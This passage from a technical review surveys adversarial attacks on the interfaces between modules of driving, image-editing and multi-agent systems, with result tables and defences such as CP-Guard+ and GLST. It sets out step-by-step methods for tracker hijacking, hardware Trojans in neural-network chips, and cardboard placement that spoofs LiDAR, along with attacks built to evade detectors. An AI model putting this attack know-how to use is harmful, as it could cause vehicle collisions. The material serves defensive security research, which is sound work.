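The same rescaling can be applied to the depth table. Dividing the features that leave VGG16's first block by 5 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 5 would give a budget of 0.003 the effect that 0.015 has in the table. PGD's success there would rise from 50.3% to 98.5%, nearly the same as the 98.8% at the image. Rescaling after the last block would raise it from 6.5% to 35.2%. Larger constants could raise success further. The ranking of layers in the table therefore depends partly on the scale of the features after training.

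The number of entries also differs. In a standard VGG16, a colour image has 150,528 entries and the last feature map, after pooling, has 25,088, so an L-infinity attacker with the same ε can change six times as many entries at the image.

The same problem affects *RobustE2E*, which reused the image budget at every interface because it had no guideline for setting one. For UniAD's driving plan, it reached the opposite conclusion from Zhang and colleagues about whether the input or the interfaces are weaker. The models and tasks differ enough that both could be right, but either result might not hold if the budgets were measured in different units.

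### Other ways to match the budgets

A fair comparison has to hold something equal, and the candidates answer different questions.

| Held equal | Can rescaling change the verdict? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute size of the change | Yes | The unit is arbitrary |
| Size relative to the feature's value | No, if set for each number separately | A feature at zero can't change at all |
| Size relative to natural variation | No, if set for each feature separately | Ignores how features vary together |
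| Information distortion | No | Hard to estimate, and blind to how later modules use the information |
| Detectability | No, if the defender refits the detector | Depends on the detector |
| Attacker cost | No, if the cost is real access or effort | Differs from system to system |

A budget set as a percentage of each feature's value suits features that stay well away from zero. ReLU layers output many exact zeros, which such a budget doesn't let the attacker change, even though activating one of those features may be what the attack requires. Setting the budget as a fraction of the whole layer's norm avoids this problem, but rescaling channels by different constants can then change whether the input or the interface appears weaker.

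Measuring noise against each feature's natural variation seems the most useful default for ranking places inside a network by vulnerability. If one feature has a standard deviation of 5 across clean images and another has a standard deviation of 0.01, noise of 0.1 is only 0.02 standard deviations in the first but ten in the second. Kumari and colleagues use a similar rule, based on how far a pixel attack moves each layer's activations.

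Counting standard deviations one feature at a time ignores how features vary together. Some features always agree on clean data, like two copies of one sensor reading, and a perturbation that makes them disagree can still appear small by this measure.

A pixel budget approximates what the human eye would notice. Comparing attacks by detectability replaces the eye with whatever software checks the features. Even for images, a norm is a poor measure of visibility. *Copying As Defense* (Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of image noise under the same L-infinity budget of 12/255. On one image editor and one set of photographs, LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, ranged from 0.12 to 0.42.

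The difficulty of carrying out an attack matters most to someone defending a particular system. Once an attacker can write to an interface, adding a lot of noise is no harder than adding a little, but without that access even a little is out of reach, so no choice of ε captures the difficulty.

### Encoder or denoiser?

Comparing two kinds of image generators partly avoids the problem of units. A latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion has an encoder and a denoiser, like the video software described earlier. The encoder passes features, called the latent, to the denoiser, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture. A pixel-space diffusion model has no encoder and runs the denoiser directly on the pixels.

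Most attacks on these models aim to protect photographs from unwanted editing. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023) introduced the two standard versions, both of which add noise to the photograph. The encoder attack pushes the photograph's latent towards a useless one, such as that of a grey image. The diffusion attack targets the whole editing process.

Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, gave both kinds of model the same pixel budget and ran PGD to maximise the denoiser's error. They then edited the attacked images and measured the results with FID, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones and is higher when the generated images are worse.

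| Model | Encoder | FID, clean | FID at 4/255 | FID at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Yes | 44 | 114 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Yes | 45 | 113 | 226 |
| DiT | Yes | 131 | 167 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | No | 109 | 109 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | No | 186 | 187 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | No | 85 | 87 | 86 |

The attack hardly affected the models without an encoder. Xue and Chen suggest that a denoiser is hard to disrupt with a little more noise because it was trained on images full of random noise. The models also differ in training data and resolution (stage I works on images of 64 × 64 pixels), so the table alone doesn't prove that the encoder causes the vulnerability.

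More direct evidence comes from putting the noise in the latent, which skips the encoder. In *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023) first ran ordinary pixel attacks on a latent diffusion model with a budget of 16/255. After both spaces were normalised, the latent had moved up to ten times as far as the pixels. They then ran PGD on the latent itself with nearly ten times the pixel budget, and the denoiser's predictions remained reasonable. With even larger budgets, the edited pictures still followed the latent they started from.

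The input is therefore the weaker point in this pipeline, for the reason shown by the linear example with tenfold amplification. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, reached a similar result for fine-tuning, where someone trains Stable Diffusion on a few photographs to make it imitate them. They optimised noise in the latents and trained the model on those latents directly. The generated pictures changed in style but otherwise differed little from the decoded latents, whereas pixel noise causes far more damage. They also attacked a pixel-space denoiser and found that the error peaked partway through the second half of the network, then shrank before the output.

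Both latent-space tests rely on a few example pictures, and neither proves that the denoiser has no weakness. If a pixel attack moves the latent ten times as far as it moves the pixels, a latent attacker with ten times the pixel budget could roughly copy the resulting latent and would then do the same damage. PGD failed to find such a latent, which suggests that the loss steered the search toward other latents.

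*On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) identifies the denoiser as the most vulnerable part. The apparent contradiction comes from a difference in the test. All the noise enters through the image, with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 and 15 steps, and the attacks differ only in which module's output they try to disturb. The study used CLIP score to measure how well edits of 100 photographs matched the requested change. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the score was 34.74 for clean images and 34.18 with random noise. Noise aimed at the encoder's output lowered it to 33.82, and noise aimed at the ResNet blocks, one type of layer in the denoiser, lowered it to 29.89.

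Noise aimed at the denoiser still passes through the encoder and can use its amplification. The result is therefore about which module image noise should target, while Xue and colleagues' result is about where to add the noise. The best target isn't settled either. On an inpainting model, which redraws only part of a picture, targeting the encoder lowered the CLIP score slightly more than targeting the ResNet blocks (33.04 against 33.44), although targeting the ResNet blocks degraded image quality more. Xue and colleagues also attacked the encoder by steering the latent towards a carefully chosen pattern, which raised FID to 375 on their strongest edits, compared with 297 for noise that maximised the denoiser's error.

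For a while the encoder was the obvious target. *AdLift* (2025), which protects 3D scenes from editing, attacks the encoder and other components because attacking the diffusion model itself had proved difficult. This changed with newer editors such as FLUX Kontext and FIBO Edit, which use transformers that process the text instruction, the photograph and the image being generated together. Abdel Magid and colleagues protected 50 photographs with image noise of up to 12/255, requested 15 edits of each, and had a vision-language model judge whether each edit succeeded.

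| Target of the image noise | FLUX, portraits | FLUX, full-body | FIBO, portraits | FIBO, full-body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 82.0% | 81.6% | 80.0% | 81.8% |
| Encoder's output | 78.0% | 81.8% | 82.3% | 81.3% |
| Denoiser's error | 52.0% | 44.2% | 52.7% | 47.6% |
| Less attention to the photograph | 21.0% | 24.9% | 59.7% | 66.4% |
| More attention to the photograph | 16.0% | 5.1% | 18.3% | 56.4% |

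The encoder attack, which steered the latent towards that of a grey image, had almost no effect. It also used by far the least compute, taking about half a minute per photograph on FLUX compared with 11 to 17 minutes for the others. The two attention attacks change how much the generated image draws on the photograph. Increasing attention to the photograph works because it leaves less for the text instruction, so the editor tends to copy the photograph and ignore the instruction.

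Another test changed only the direction in which the noise pushed the attention, keeping the layers, pixel budget and number of steps fixed. On full-body photographs in FLUX, the edit success rate was 81.6% without noise, 80.7% when the noise pushed attention down, and 5.1% when it pushed attention up.

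## Can a real attacker produce a perturbation at an interface?

In the interface-level experiments described so far, researchers changed features inside a model that ran on their own computers. To do this to someone else's system, an attacker can either gain write access to the interface or change the input so that the upstream modules compute the harmful values.

According to *AD²*, earlier attacks on end-to-end driving, including the module-wise attack, assumed that the attacker had unrealistic access. That seems fair for access to the memory of a car's computer, but some interfaces are much more exposed. The table lists interfaces from least to most exposed.

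| Interface | What the attacker needs | What else the same access allows |
|---|---|---|
| Memory inside one program | Code running with that program's privileges | Changing the weights, the planned path or the steering command |
| Circuits in a chip | A role in designing or making the chip | Changing the weights or the output layer |
| Messages between programs | A foothold on the internal network, or control of one program | Often, forging the planner's output or the steering command |
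| Features sent over a network | Control of the link, or of one sender | On the link, perhaps changing the reply; as a sender, often nothing more |

### Memory and chips

UniAD's modules run inside one program, so the features that pass between them exist only in memory, for a fraction of a second per frame. An attacker would have to run code inside that program or corrupt its memory at the right moment. They would also need noise that suits the current scene. The module-wise attack finds such noise with ten forward and backward passes, so the attacker would have to finish these before the next frame or use a pattern computed in advance. The same access would let them overwrite the planner's six waypoints, which takes 12 numbers and no gradients.

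A company that helps to make a chip has a different kind of access. Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, consider an attacker in the supply chain of a chip that has a trained network built into its circuits. The attacker knows the architecture and the weights but not the training or test data. They add a hardware Trojan, a small hidden circuit that changes the values in one layer when a chosen trigger input arrives. The design has three steps:

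1. Run the trigger input through the network and record the values that reach the target layer.
2. Search for changes to the target layer's output that make the remaining layers give a wrong answer, altering as few neurons as possible.
3. Add circuits that make those changes only when values very close to the recorded ones appear.

Clements and Lao tested this on two seven-layer image classifiers, so the boundary between two layers again stands in for an interface. They simulated the attack in software and only sketched the circuits. In one test they used an ordinary test image as the trigger and counted any wrong label as a success. The attack worked every time at every layer, and the altered network agreed with the original on all the other test images. Multiplying their percentages by the layer sizes gives the approximate number of neurons the Trojan had to alter.

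| Layer | MNIST classifier | CIFAR-10 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 81 |
| 2 | 25 | 216 |
| 3 | 5 | 66 |
| 4 | 20 | 9 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 (output) | 1 | 1 |

By this count, an attacker gains nothing by tampering with the early layers, because altering one neuron in the output layer is enough. The attacker in this scenario could also change the weights, but Clements and Lao do not consider that option because they expect it to work much like existing software attacks.

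### Messages and network links

Many robots run their modules as separate programs that exchange messages. An attacker who reaches the internal network, or takes over one program, can send false messages without modifying the other programs. The first version of ROS, a widely used framework for robot software, did not authenticate senders by default. On such a system, an attacker can forge a steering command about as easily as a detection. A stricter system might let a hijacked perception program send detections but not steering commands.

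A forger may need to change very few numbers. In OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the perception module sends the planner the two lane lines, a predicted path, and a confidence score for each line. The planner takes a weighted average of the lines and the path, and it gives the lines less weight when their scores are low. In a simplified version, suppose the lines put the lane's centre at 0 metres and the predicted path lies 1 metre to the left. With a weight of 0.9 on the lines, the planner aims 0.1 metres to the left. If forged scores lower that weight to 0.2, it aims 0.8 metres to the left.

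In *WIP*, Liang, Jiao and colleagues perturbed the interfaces between a car's modules by placing a patch designed to look like dirt on a simulated road. Their threat model excludes attackers who can modify the car's software. They traced the patch's effect through each interface. The confidence scores dropped before the car reached the patch. The planner then relied more on the predicted path, which had bent to the left, and the car drifted more than a metre sideways into the opposite lane. When the attack could alter only 10% of the patch's pixels, the car stayed in its lane. In a follow-up, *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, Jiao, Liang and colleagues describe the confidence score as an interface between perception and the modules that follow it, because it both signals an attack and influences the planned path.

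Features that cross a communications network are the most exposed. In split computing, an outsider who controls the link can change the features sent to the server, but may be able to change the server's answer just as easily. Encryption and authentication can block this outsider, but they do not stop a legitimate sender that has turned malicious, such as one of several cars that share features or a language-model agent that passes its internal state to another. This sender can alter part of what the receiver processes but has no direct access to the receiver's output.

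### Why not rewrite the steering command?

An attacker who can rewrite features in a car's memory could often rewrite the steering command instead. Changing the output is simpler, needs no optimisation and works every time, so it is not obvious why an attacker would target the features. This objection is hard to answer for attacks on memory and chips.

One reply is that small changes to features are harder to notice, but that depends on what the defender monitors. A sudden swerve might fail a plausibility check on the steering, whereas a false forecast leads to a plan that is reasonable given the planner's input. But an attacker could also change the steering command slightly, or only at a critical moment. The test data didn't reveal Clements and Lao's Trojan because its trigger was rare, even though in the test above they set no limit on how far it could move a neuron's value.

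The objection is much weaker when the attacker controls only one sender. A car that shares features with other cars cannot control their steering, so sending false features may be its only way to influence them. The same is true of a hijacked perception program on a robot that restricts which programs can send motor commands.

Interface attacks can also be useful tests when no realistic attacker exists. If a planner copes with every change up to a given size in the features it receives, no upstream fault within that size can break it, whether the cause is an attacker, fog or a software bug. Showing this takes a mathematical proof or at least a very thorough search, not just one failed attack. A successful attack is harder to interpret, because it may rely on features that no real input produces.

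### Hijacking a tracker through the camera

An attacker without write access has to work through the input. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, attacked the hand-off from object detection to tracking this way. Their detector draws boxes around the objects in each video frame, and a separate tracker links the boxes across frames. The tracker estimates each object's position and velocity, predicts where its next box should be, and corrects the estimate when a matching box arrives.

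Trackers tolerate detection errors. A typical tracker starts following an object only after detecting it in several consecutive frames, and drops it only after many frames without a match. At 30 frames per second, the recommended settings are 6 frames to start and 60 to drop. An attacker who only hides a car from the detector must therefore succeed for 60 frames in a row, or two seconds. According to Jia and colleagues, that takes a success rate of over 98% per frame, which no published attack had reached.

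Their attack, tracker hijacking, exploits the error correction instead:

1. An adversarial patch on the back of a car makes the detector lose the car's true box and report a similar box, shifted slightly in a direction the attacker chooses.
2. The false box is close enough to the predicted position that the tracker accepts it as the same car. The tracker reads the shift as movement and updates the car's velocity.
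3. When the patch stops working a few frames later, the true box returns, but by now the tracker expects the car somewhere else and does not match the two.

The false track can then last for 60 frames without a matching box, while the real car has no track until the detector has found it in 6 frames. If the patch is on a parked car, the victim may brake because the car seems to pull out. If the patch is on the car ahead, the victim may briefly lose track of that car and hit it.

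The attacker wants the largest shift that the tracker will still accept. For example, suppose the boxes are 100 pixels wide and the tracker requires an overlap (shared area divided by the area the two boxes cover together) of at least 0.3. A sideways shift of s pixels gives an overlap of (100 − s)/(100 + s), so the attacker can move the box by up to 53 pixels. Jia and colleagues also require the false box to overlap the patch, which further limits where the attacker can place it.

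The attack was tested on 20 video clips, ten for each scenario, chosen from 100 random ones. It needed two to three frames on average. With three attacked frames it succeeded nearly every time, compared with at most 25% for an attack that only hid the car. Even one frame was enough in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on how much weight the tracker gave new detections relative to its own predictions.

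These figures count only the frames in which the patch fooled the detector. Jia and colleagues added every patch digitally and counted an attack as successful when the tracker could no longer match the real car to an existing track. They didn't measure braking or collisions.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ControlLoc*, found the original attack much less effective, even on digital images. They argue that it fails to optimise two goals together, hiding the true box and creating the false one. Their version first searches for the best place for the patch, then optimises both goals with a new procedure. It succeeded 98.1% of the time on average in digital tests, about four times as often as the original, and 77.5% of the time with a printed patch on a real car. In a simulator running Baidu's Apollo driving software, it caused a collision or an unnecessary emergency stop in 81.3% of runs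 on average. The attacker needs full knowledge of the detector but not of the tracker.

### From edited trajectories to cardboard at the roadside

The next interface in such a pipeline connects the tracker to the trajectory predictor, which takes each vehicle's recent positions and forecasts where it will go. Researchers first attacked this interface by editing the recorded positions, and later found physical ways to produce such edits.

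In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) used PGD to change the positions of one vehicle near the victim. They wanted an attacker to be able to drive the altered path, so they moved each position by at most 1 metre and kept speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration within three standard deviations of the average in the data. If a change Δ broke any of these limits, they shrank it to θΔ, using the largest θ that met them all.

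Across ten combinations of models and datasets, the average forecast error rose by 167%. In 62.2% of the attacks, the forecast moved by more than half a lane width, the paper's threshold for a likely change in the victim's driving. On one dataset, perturbations of at most 0.2 metres still raised the error by 86%. An attack that used only the model's outputs did about as well as PGD, probably because the search covers just a few pairs of coordinates.

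In one case, a car driving straight beside the victim appeared to be changing lanes. Under Apollo's planning rules, the victim would have braked at 12 m/s², harder than the software's normal maximum. Zhang and colleagues describe the attack as a way to find the worst realistic cases. It is a useful test, but a real attacker is not very plausible because they would have to follow the computed path almost exactly. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) made the paths more realistic by including a model of vehicle dynamics in the optimisation. The attack still raised general prediction error by more than 50% and caused simulated cars to leave the road or hit other vehicles.

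*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that no longer requires the attacker to drive. The attacker places small objects, such as sheets of cardboard, around a parked car. LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, picks up extra points from these objects, which cause the detector to misjudge the parked car's position and heading. The predictor then forecasts that the car will pull out in front of the victim.

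The pipeline has non-differentiable steps, so the attacker cannot pass a gradient from the forecast back to the cardboard. Lou and colleagues work backwards from the interface instead:

1. They try a sample of object positions and record how each one changes the detected box. This shows which errors are physically possible. In their data, most position errors stayed within 1 metre, while the heading errors fell into clusters, including a complete reversal.
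2. They run PGD on three numbers that enter the predictor, the parked car's two coordinates and its heading. The loss rewards a forecast close to the victim's planned path, and the noise must stay within the range that the sample showed to be possible.
3. They find the sampled object positions that come closest to producing the desired error, then test nearby positions to improve the match.

The noise affects only the most recent of the five past states that the predictor receives. On one predictor, attacking the oldest state reduced the average distance between the forecast and the victim's planned path from 6.3 to 5.9 metres, while attacking the newest reduced it to 3.9 metres. On the other predictor, attacking the newest state reduced it to 2.7 metres. Perturbing only one state also makes the attack less sensitive to the victim's speed, and PGD averages the loss over a range of speeds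 to reduce that sensitivity too.

On 100 recorded scenes, the forecast crossed the victim's planned path in up to 63% of cases. Lou and colleagues call this the collision rate, although no crash takes place. The backward search did better with 400 queries to the driving software than a search over random positions did with 2,000.

They then drove a test car past a parked Tesla with two A3-sized sheets of cardboard beside it, and fed the sensor data to the driving software. The attack moved the planned path by more than a metre in 18 of 20 trials at 5 or 10 km/h, while randomly placed cardboard never did. Moving the sheets by 0.1 metres reduced the success rate to three in five, and by 0.3 metres to one in five. The effect also fades once the victim car has passed the point the attacker chose.

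These results are also evidence on whether changes at an interface are hard to notice. The errors were hard to notice mainly when the defender used a check that wasn't designed to find them. An existing consistency check, which looks for boxes that don't behave like the type of object they are labeled as, flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes. A check that Lou and colleagues designed for this attack, which looks for impossible changes in heading, flagged 178.

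The method resembles the Latent Attack on image classifiers, which also chose damaging features first and then looked for an input to produce them, with little benefit. Lou and colleagues had an easier problem because they needed to match only three numbers and already knew roughly which values were reachable. Tracker hijacking has the same advantage, since a box is only a few numbers. UniAD's tracker passes on 256 learned numbers for each vehicle, and neither attack shows that an outsider could control these 256 numbers as precisely.

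### What sensor-level attacks do to whole driving systems

An attacker may not need that precision. *AD²* tested three attacks on camera images in closed-loop driving in the CARLA simulator. The attacker could neither query the driving model nor see inside it, and the LiDAR and other sensors kept working normally. The attacks were:

- blur, of the kind that sound waves cause when they disturb a camera's stabiliser;
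- ghost objects, added as image noise with an L-infinity budget of 4 or 8 and optimised without access to the driving model;
- coloured strips, of the kind that electromagnetic interference causes between the camera and the computer.

The third attack does tamper with a hand-off, but it is one before the first neural module. Liao, Yan and colleagues explain in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* that the interference makes the camera lose rows of image data, so the software misreads the colours. They cite an earlier demonstration with equipment as small as a credit card. In their own simulated attacks on highway images, severe interference cut one driving network's detection score from 0.742 to 0.212. The attacker has only crude control over the result and cannot set individual pixels.

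The table gives the driving score for two models, Transfuser and Interfuser. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. For example, a model that completes the route but collides with other vehicles twice scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36. The simulation ran at 20 frames per second, so an attack on every 11th frame disturbs the cameras about twice a second.

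| Model | Attack | Every frame | Every 4th frame | Every 11th frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser (100 without attack) | Blur | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| | Ghost objects, budget 8 | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 |
| | Strips, high severity | 0.3 | 100 | 21.6 |
| Interfuser (74.2 without attack) | Blur | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| | Ghost objects, budget 8 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| | Strips, high severity | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100 |

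Constant blur almost completely disabled both models. Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights before getting stuck. Interfuser was generally more robust to the other two attacks, which *AD²* attributes to a safety controller that checks its decisions. That controller also makes Interfuser so cautious that it ran out of time on the clean route, which is why one of its attacked runs in the table scores higher than its clean run.

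The smaller differences mean little, because all the results come from a single 1,130-metre route and small changes in timing can alter how the surrounding traffic behaves. For instance, with a budget of 4, ghost objects in every fourth frame reduced Transfuser's score to 1.1, while ghost objects in every frame left it at 23.4.

The scores can't be compared directly with the module-wise results on UniAD, because the models and measures differ and the blur is plainly visible. They still weaken the practical case for attacking a car's internal interfaces, because an attacker who doesn't mind a visible disturbance can make these models crash without gradients, labels or any access to the software.

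## What happens when vehicles share intermediate features?

In collaborative perception, nearby cars share what their sensors pick up, so each car can detect objects that are out of range or hidden, such as behind a parked lorry. This creates an interface that any participant can write to, including a stranger.

Most recent systems share features, in four steps:

1. Each car runs an encoder on its LiDAR data, which produces a bird's-eye-view grid of features, much like UniAD's.
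2. It sends this feature map to nearby cars, along with its own position and heading.
3. The receiver shifts and rotates each map into its own coordinates, so that a given cell means the same patch of road in every map.
4. It fuses the maps into one, for example by averaging them, and runs a detector on the result.

Cars could also share raw point clouds, which keep the most information but need far more bandwidth, or finished detections, which need little bandwidth but lose detail. The choice also affects how hard an attack is, according to Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*. Forging a detection is trivial because the attacker just sends a box in the wrong place. Forging raw data requires a physically plausible point cloud. They consider shared features the hardest target because false features must still produce the box the attacker wants after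 being fused with those of honest cars.

### One malicious car among several

Research on this threat largely starts with *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (2021), in which Tu, Wang and colleagues attacked two systems. In the first, named ShapeNet after its source of 3D objects, two to seven simulated drones view objects on a table. In the second, up to seven cars share LiDAR features through a model called V2VNet. All participants run the same network, so a malicious one knows the weights. The attacker adds noise to its own feature map, changing each number by at most 0.1.

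The attack lowers the confidence scores of objects the victim would otherwise detect and raises the scores of false detections in empty places. It uses the victim's output without the attack as the reference for both, so it needs no labels, unlike the module-wise attack on UniAD. However, it needs the other cars' features from the same frame, and Zhang, Zhang and Mao argue that these would reach a real attacker too late.

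The table gives V2VNet's average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when the detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. A predicted box counts as correct only if its overlap with a real object exceeds 0.7. The last three fusion rules use a graph neural network (GNN), which passes information between the maps before the detector runs.

| Fusion rule | Clean, 2 cars | 4 cars | 6 cars | Attacked, 2 cars | 4 cars | 6 cars |
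|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.09 | 89.25 | 92.43 | 0.90 | 12.93 | 41.77 |
| GNN with mean (standard) | 82.19 | 89.93 | 92.94 | 7.55 | 52.31 | 76.18 |
| GNN with median | 82.11 | 87.12 | 90.75 | 12.80 | 67.70 | 86.30 |
| GNN with soft median | 82.19 | 89.67 | 92.49 | 21.53 | 61.37 | 84.99 |

Uniform random noise of the same size had no effect on detection, so the damage comes from the direction of the noise.

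Adding honest cars dilutes the attack. In a plain average, noise of 0.1 from one car moves the fused feature by 0.05 when there are two cars and by 0.017 when there are six. Even so, six cars including one attacker scored 76.18 under the standard rule, lower than two honest cars scored. The protection also depends on how much noise the attacker can add, since noise of 0.3 would move the six-car average by 0.05, as much as 0.1 moves the two-car average.

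A median resists a single outlier better than a mean does. But cars share features to see around obstacles, and a median can discard something that only one car has seen. This may be why the median lowered clean precision by about two points with six cars.

Several attackers do more damage than one, especially if they optimise their noise together. With four cars in total, two attackers reduced precision to 39.02 when working independently and to 28.31 when working together. Three attackers reduced it to 24.27 and 12.07, respectively.

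These attacks on V2VNet took only one gradient step per frame, and they were effective because each frame's noise started from the previous frame's noise. When Tu and colleagues made the attacker start over in each frame, precision with two cars fell only to 56.98.

Adversarial training on noisy features worked very well. The next table shows precision with four cars for models trained and tested against different numbers of cooperating attackers.

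| Attackers in training | None in test | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.93 | 52.31 | 28.31 | 12.07 |
| 1 | 90.09 | 90.00 | 81.95 | 75.28 |
| 2 | 89.71 | 89.68 | 88.91 | 88.33 |
| 3 | 89.55 | 89.51 | 88.94 | 88.51 |

Training against one attacker left a gap when three attacked. Training against two or three nearly closed it and lowered clean precision by less than half a point. One reason may be that the honest cars' maps still contain the information the attacker corrupts, whereas a network with a single camera has no other source for it. However, the test attacks resembled the training attacks, and an attacker who took more steps or used a larger budget might do better.

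### Same task, different features

An attacker without the model's weights has to build the noise on a surrogate model. Against shared features, this failed almost completely. With two participants, surrogate noise lowered precision only from 66.28 to 66.21 on ShapeNet and from 82.19 to 81.31 on V2VNet. White-box noise, which is built using the model's own weights, lowered the ShapeNet score to below 1.

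The failure occurred even though the surrogates had the same architecture and training data as the victims. Training optimizes a network's final output and doesn't fix what each feature means. Suppose the victim's encoder describes a patch of road with two numbers, the first high for "car" and the second high for "empty road". A surrogate may learn the same two numbers in the opposite order. Noise of (+0.1, −0.1) then hides a car from the surrogate but makes the same car more obvious to the victim. Pixels don't have this problem because every model receives them in the same order.

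To align the surrogate's features with the victim's, Tu and colleagues let the attacker record feature maps that the victim's system transmits, but not the sensor data behind them. The attacker trains the surrogate alongside a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish the surrogate's maps from the recorded ones. The surrogate is trained both to detect objects well and to produce maps that the discriminator mistakes for recorded ones, which pushes its features towards the victim's. Noise from the aligned surrogate lowered precision to 42.59 on ShapeNet and 72.45 on V2VNet.

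Refining the noise using an intermediate layer brought the ShapeNet score down to 35.69. Randomly resizing the input during optimisation, which often helps attacks on images, weakened the attack here because resizing a feature map moves the objects in it.

The aligned attack is black-box only in a limited sense, because the attacker doesn't know the weights but has intercepted messages and uses the right architecture and dataset. On V2VNet, its result of 72.45 is still far from the white-box result of 7.55.

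### Which messages are worth changing?

An attacker on a network link may be able to alter only some of the messages that a victim receives. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) presents a way to choose which ones in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error to cooperate in simulated tasks. The method takes the gradient of the attack's loss with respect to each message, sums the absolute values, and attacks the messages with the largest totals. Each total is the gradient's L1 norm, which also determined the damage from small interface noise in the earlier linear example.

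Ranking messages this way usually helped the attacker a little. In one hunting game, where agents share everything they observe, the team earned 35.6 points without an attack. With three quarters of time steps under attack, it earned 20.8 when the attacker picked messages at random and 17.1 when the attacker ranked them. But in a traffic game with up to 20 agents, which had the most messages to choose from, ranking gave no clear advantage. The team scored −201.2 with random choice and −190.4 with ranking, compared with −28.2 without an attack.

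The choice of loss mattered far more in the traffic game. A loss that only discourages the victim's usual action left the score at about −31. Standen and colleagues got stronger attacks from losses that favour the action the victim rates worst.

Since agents in this game can only stop or go, all the losses push the victim towards the same alternative. The difference probably comes from timing, because the attack also uses the gradient to decide which agent to attack and when. The gradient of the ordinary loss is largest when an agent is undecided and either action may be acceptable, whereas the gradients of the other losses are largest when the agent is confident.

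The attacks had little effect on agents that had learned to send messages of two numbers. In the traffic game, the score was −25.8 without an attack, and the two attacks that used the new losses never pushed it below −27.1. Bad messages may do less harm when agents rely less on messages, but Standen and colleagues tested only one such protocol. Some attacks improved the team's score, a sign that the agents were not playing well to begin with.

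The receiver can also weight messages by their estimated reliability. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) train each agent to do this in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*. For example, an agent that has searched a location and found nothing has reason to doubt a message that places the target there.

### Finding the malicious sender

Several recent defences for cars compare incoming feature maps in a similar way. *CP-Guard+* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the receiving car is trustworthy and that the attackers know the model's weights. After alignment, the defence subtracts each incoming map from the receiver's own, and a trained classifier uses the difference to label the sender as malicious or benign. The receiver then excludes the maps from flagged cars.

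On V2X-Sim, a simulated driving dataset, precision without an attack was 79.94, with a box counted as correct at an overlap of 0.5. The table gives averages over three iterative attacks. ROBOSAC and MADE are earlier defences that check whether cars' detections agree.

| Defence | 1 attacker, budget 0.25 | 2 attackers, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.15 | 1.27 |
| ROBOSAC | 62.21 | 59.70 |
| MADE | 65.33 | 63.15 |
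| CP-Guard+ | 71.88 | 63.64 |

The classifier wrongly flagged about one honest map in a thousand. At a budget of 0.1, it caught 99% of PGD attacks but only 57% of single-step attacks and 56% of maps with random noise. Missing the random noise may not matter much, because it did so little harm to V2VNet. Single-step attacks are more worrying, and the classifier caught only 29% of them when it had not been trained on them. Hu and colleagues did not test attackers who optimise their noise to fool both the classifier and the detector.

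Attackers can also hide by controlling the kind of errors they cause. Pretend Benign, an attack from 2025, leaves the receiver's most confident detections mostly alone. It hides objects that the receiver can barely see and invents others where the receiver sees little. *GLST* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Where2comm, which saves bandwidth by sending only the parts of the map that seem most useful for detection. On the simulated OPV2V dataset, a single PGD attacker lowered precision from 0.91 to 0.04 but raised the number of false boxes per frame from 0.87 to about 30. Pretend Benign lowered precision to 0.37 with only 2.65 false boxes per frame.

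He et al. argue that Where2comm amplifies such attacks because false features that look useful are more likely to be sent and weighted heavily in fusion. This is plausible, but they did not run the same attacks on a system that sends full feature maps, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Their defence, GLST, gives each sender a trust score and weights its features by that score. The score combines three comparisons: the sender's whole feature map with everyone else's, its most important regions with a consensus, and the spatial pattern in those regions with the receiver's. LUCIA, an earlier defence, judges each car by the overall distance between its map and the others. The next table gives precision under Pretend Benign.

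| Defence | 1 attacker | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| ROBOSAC | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| LUCIA | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| GLST | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

LUCIA was the best defence against one attacker but nearly useless against two. He et al. attribute this to a false consensus, in which malicious maps resemble one another and so look normal. The attackers in this test didn't coordinate, but they all followed the gradient of the same loss, which may be enough to make their features similar. GLST avoids this problem partly by using the receiver's own map as a reference. All the attackers had access to the perception model's weights, but none optimised their noise to evade GLST. The tests also cover only Where2comm and one dataset.

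#### When the receiver's own features may be false

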